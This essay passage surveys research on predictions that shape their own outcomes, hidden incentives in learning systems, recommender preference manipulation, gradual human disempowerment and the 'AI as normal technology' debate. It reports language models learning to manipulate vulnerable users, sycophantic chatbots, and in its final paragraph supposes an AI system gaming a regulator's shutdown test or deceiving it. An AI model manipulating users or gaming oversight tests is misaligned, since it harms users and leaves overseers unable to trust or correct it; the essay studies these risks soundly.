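*Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, analyzes what happens when a model's predictions change the outcomes it predicts. In one example, a bank predicts that a borrower may not repay, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes repayment harder and default more likely. The paper also examines what happens when the bank retrains its model on the results. Performative power measures how much predictions can change outcomes.

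Suppose a city website forecasts how many hundreds of people will visit a street market each Saturday. Stallholders read the forecast. When it is high, more of them turn up, and that attracts more visitors. On average:

visitors = 10 + 0.5 × forecast

Suppose a site forecasts attendance at an event. A thousand people would come anyway, and the forecast attracts additional people equal to half the number it predicts. If the site forecasts 1,000, then 1,500 come. The site retrains and forecasts 1,500, and 1,750 come. The next forecasts are 1,750, 1,875 and about 1,940. Each round halves the remaining distance to 2,000, and a forecast of 2,000 brings exactly 2,000 people. Retraining then no longer changes the forecast, and Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

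At that point, half of the market's visitors are there because of the forecast, but an observer would find the forecasts accurate and might conclude that the website only describes the market.

Retraining doesn't always converge on a stable forecast. If each forecast visitor attracted 1.2 real ones instead of half a one, the forecasts would run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep growing without limit. If people avoided crowds, so that visitors = 30 − forecast, the site would alternate between 10 and 20 and never reach 15, the one forecast that would come true. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the data and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may not converge.

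*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that when the influence is strong, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute. The paper also proves that algorithms that keep learning can still reach a form of stability, however people respond to the predictions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives another reason why retraining may settle. A stable signal is the part of the outcome that the model doesn't influence, such as the thousand people who come to the market regardless. Hardt proved that if such a signal exists, and the training method keeps the model's parameters from growing too large, retraining converges on the signal's direction however strong the model's influence is. Direction means the pattern of which cases score high or low, so the forecasts may still be wrong in size.

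Hardt thinks this also helps explain why language models can remain stable when they train on text that models wrote. The 2023 survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* reports an earlier result that retraining such models converges if a small enough share of the new training data comes from previous models.

The forecast that retraining settles on does not always have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their numbers can be applied to a school. Suppose a pupil's chance of passing an exam is 70% if the school forecasts 50%, and rises by 0.2 points for every point added to the forecast. Retraining settles at 75%, which is also the share of pupils who pass when given that forecast. But the forecast with the smallest average squared error is about 83%, although only about 77% of those pupils pass. The higher forecast overstates the pupils' chances,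 but it moves the pass rate further from 50%, which makes results easier to predict. Here the side effect is harmless, since more pupils pass, but a system that learned to exploit it elsewhere might cause harm.

### When training rewards the change

Ordinary retraining doesn't search for the 83% forecast, because it treats the latest data as fixed. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning system would start to exploit its own influence. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. They call an incentive hidden if a system could do better by causing such a shift but its training method never leads it to. They worried that a small change to the method could reveal the incentive, even if the measure of success stayed the same.

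In one test, an agent plays a game against its past self, and its reward in each round depends on what it does in that round and what it did in the one before.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that defects gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. Always defecting therefore earns −0.5 a round, while always cooperating earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximize only its reward in the current round, so it should defect. Cooperating counts as failing the test, because it means the agent has learned to give up reward now to improve its future surroundings.

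Agents that learned in the ordinary way almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly changes every agent's settings. Many agents now cooperated, especially in large populations. No agent looked beyond the current round, but those that happened to cooperate improved their surroundings, scored higher and were copied more often. This resembles how natural selection favors dam-building.

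Selection among agents wasn't the only cause. Even without any copying, Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that the pricing programs used, failed the test in three of five runs and kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly compared repeated cooperation, which earns 0, with repeated defection, which earns −0.5.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing readers an article always increased their interest in that topic, and readers who disliked their recommendations visited less often, so some change was certain. But with population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, readers' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. Within a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the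 time. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training, so a test on a weak system could miss the problem in a stronger one.

They proposed moving the agents among several copies of the environment, so that when one agent improved its surroundings, another got the benefit. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in the simple tests but did not work in the news simulation.

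Other simulations have found similar incentives. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard Q-learning recommender learned to change simulated users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that a system trained for long-term results has a direct incentive to make people easier to satisfy. It proposes using past data to predict how a new recommender would change people before its release, and penalising changes outside a range of "safe shifts". That range could be based on how people's tastes would drift without the recommender. This baseline is hard to observe for people who have used recommenders for years, and AI as a whole has a similar missing baseline.

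In all three studies, the researchers decided how the simulated people would respond, so the results show what training can reward, not how much real readers have changed. Research on chatbots is closer to current products. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users in a study presented in 2025. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the rest properly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

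The GPT-4o update is a real example of training that rewarded an effect on users that the developers did not want, since nobody at OpenAI had asked for flattery. It shows that a chatbot can learn to please people in the moment, but not that it can learn to change what will please them next month. Learning that would require a training signal that tracked the same people over time, as in the news simulation.

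### Systems that no longer need people

An owner, a user or an AI system might also set out to change a market or a government. But the largest changes could happen without a planner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system seizing it.

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Another is that these systems need people to do the work, pay the taxes and pass on ideas, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably willing to do these things. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

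The economy is the simplest case. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has been about 60% for over a century. Shops sell coffee because people can pay for it, mostly with money they earn by working. If AI does the work, workers no longer get most of the money, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. Competition speeds this up, since a firm that closely supervises its AI systems may lose business to one that doesn't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled applicants and more reason to use AI.

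In the milder outcome, people grow richer but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the harsher one, AI companies and systems outbid people for land and energy, so people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous.

An idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them, which has limited the harm that culture can do. This limit weakens if AI systems can also hold and spread ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm has been slight, but Sydney shows that AI systems can help keep a cultural pattern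 going.

Suppose a government raises 85 of every 100 euros from taxes on people's wages and spending. A month-long general strike would cut off most of its income, so it has good reason to negotiate. Now suppose that taxes on AI companies' profits supply 80 of every 100 euros, and that software runs the tax office and much of the police. The same strike would cost the government at most 20 of every 100 euros, and no officer could refuse the orders that software carries out. This could happen without any change to the constitution or the voting rules.

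Protecting people in one system can weaken them in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy coffee, but they now depend on a state that depends less on them. Companies can also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which brings in more profit. According to Kulveit and colleagues, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process, and making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough. They think the process could end in human extinction if it went far enough.

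Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. These states are a partial removal experiment, since their governments depend less on their people's taxes. The results are mixed. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remains one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed many countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that rising oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Institutions that people built while the state needed them may therefore last for decades after that need has shrunk. But even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of that work too.

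*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted. This criticism weakens the case for the extreme outcome, in which AI replaces people almost everywhere, but the milder loss of influence requires only that AI stay good enough to supply a large part of the state's revenue.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They see it as a tool like electricity, which transformed society but remained under human control. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which is close to ecosystem engineering, and argue that people gained this power through technology, with little change in their biology. On this view,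 AI adds to the power of the people who use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades because a new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they rebuilt their factories around it. A tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in its developer's own tests missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown greatly since then, so the figure is a poor guide to current use, but having a tool is still different from relying on it.

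They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining power. The methods are mostly old, such as giving a program access only to what it needs, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, a speculative risk. They also expect an agent that pursues a single goal over a long period, the kind that worries Krueger and colleagues, to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

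Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether the economy will keep needing people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of directing and controlling AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI's work will be too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They say that a person who has to approve every action either starts approving without checking or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits and monitoring, which could keep AI under control but might require only ten auditors at a firm that once had a thousand employees.

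Narayanan and Kapoor's market argument has the same gap. They expect firms to avoid badly controlled AI because its mistakes are expensive. But that gives firms a reason to buy AI that reliably does what they want, including AI that replaces their staff. They do take such harms seriously. They expect inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of democracy to matter more than an AI takeover, but they think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

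The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe is gradual, so slow adoption doesn't refute it either. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Slow adoption does give people more time to respond, which matters a great deal if institutions take years to write rules.

The most detailed reply came from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment (giving AI systems the right aims). In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that an AI system can't overcome outside obstacles by improving its own design. They also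 acknowledged that the harm from flattering chatbots had surprised most observers.

The two sides agreed on more than they expected. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published by the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, they wrote that AI is a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and cheaper. They agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the result would not be normal at all, and that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

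When *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, its writers' middle estimates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint statement, they had moved to 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defends the normal view "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs, and doubts that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work.

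Some measurements would help settle the matter. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, how many major company decisions are made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, pay for overseeing AI should replace much of the pay that automation removes. If labour's share keeps falling while AI's share rises, the economy needs people less, even if they control AI well.

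### What ecology adds

Ecology helps us understand changes that are slow, unplanned and cumulative. The street market came to depend on its forecast over several rounds of retraining, each of which looked like a routine correction. Many firms can together move towards a society that can do without workers, even if none of them wants one. Rainey's account of AI systems as lasting infrastructure likewise does not require anyone to intend the change. Ecologists also know that a community may not return to its earlier state when the cause of a change disappears.

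If people become less important as taxpayers, the state may do less for them. This has a partial parallel in nature. Many plants feed bees because they need bees to carry their pollen. In 2023 Samson Acoca-Pidolle, Pierre-Olivier Cheptou and colleagues compared field pansies near Paris with plants grown from seeds that botanists had collected there 20 to 30 years earlier. The modern plants needed bees less because they pollinated themselves more often, and they also fed bees less, with flowers about 10% smaller and about 20% less nectar.

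The similarity ends there, because the pansies did not replace the bees with anything and bees never controlled how a meadow works. People built economies and states partly to serve themselves, and they can defend their position with laws and votes as well as their labour. Ecology has terms for a species that competes with another or displaces it, but none for a newcomer that takes over the work of the participants whose needs kept the system in check.

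It also has no term for an engineer that can predict its own effects. This matters for removal experiments, on which much of the comparison relies. *Pisaster* could not know why Paine was clearing the rock, and the mussels did not grow differently to influence his results. If a regulator announced that it would switch off an AI supplier's system for a week to see how far banks depend on it, the supplier could help its customers set up a temporary replacement, and the regulator would find little dependence. The supplier could also let the week go badly to make its system seem indispensable. An AI system that understood the test might do either without its owner's instruction, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. The regulator would learn more from an unexpected outage.
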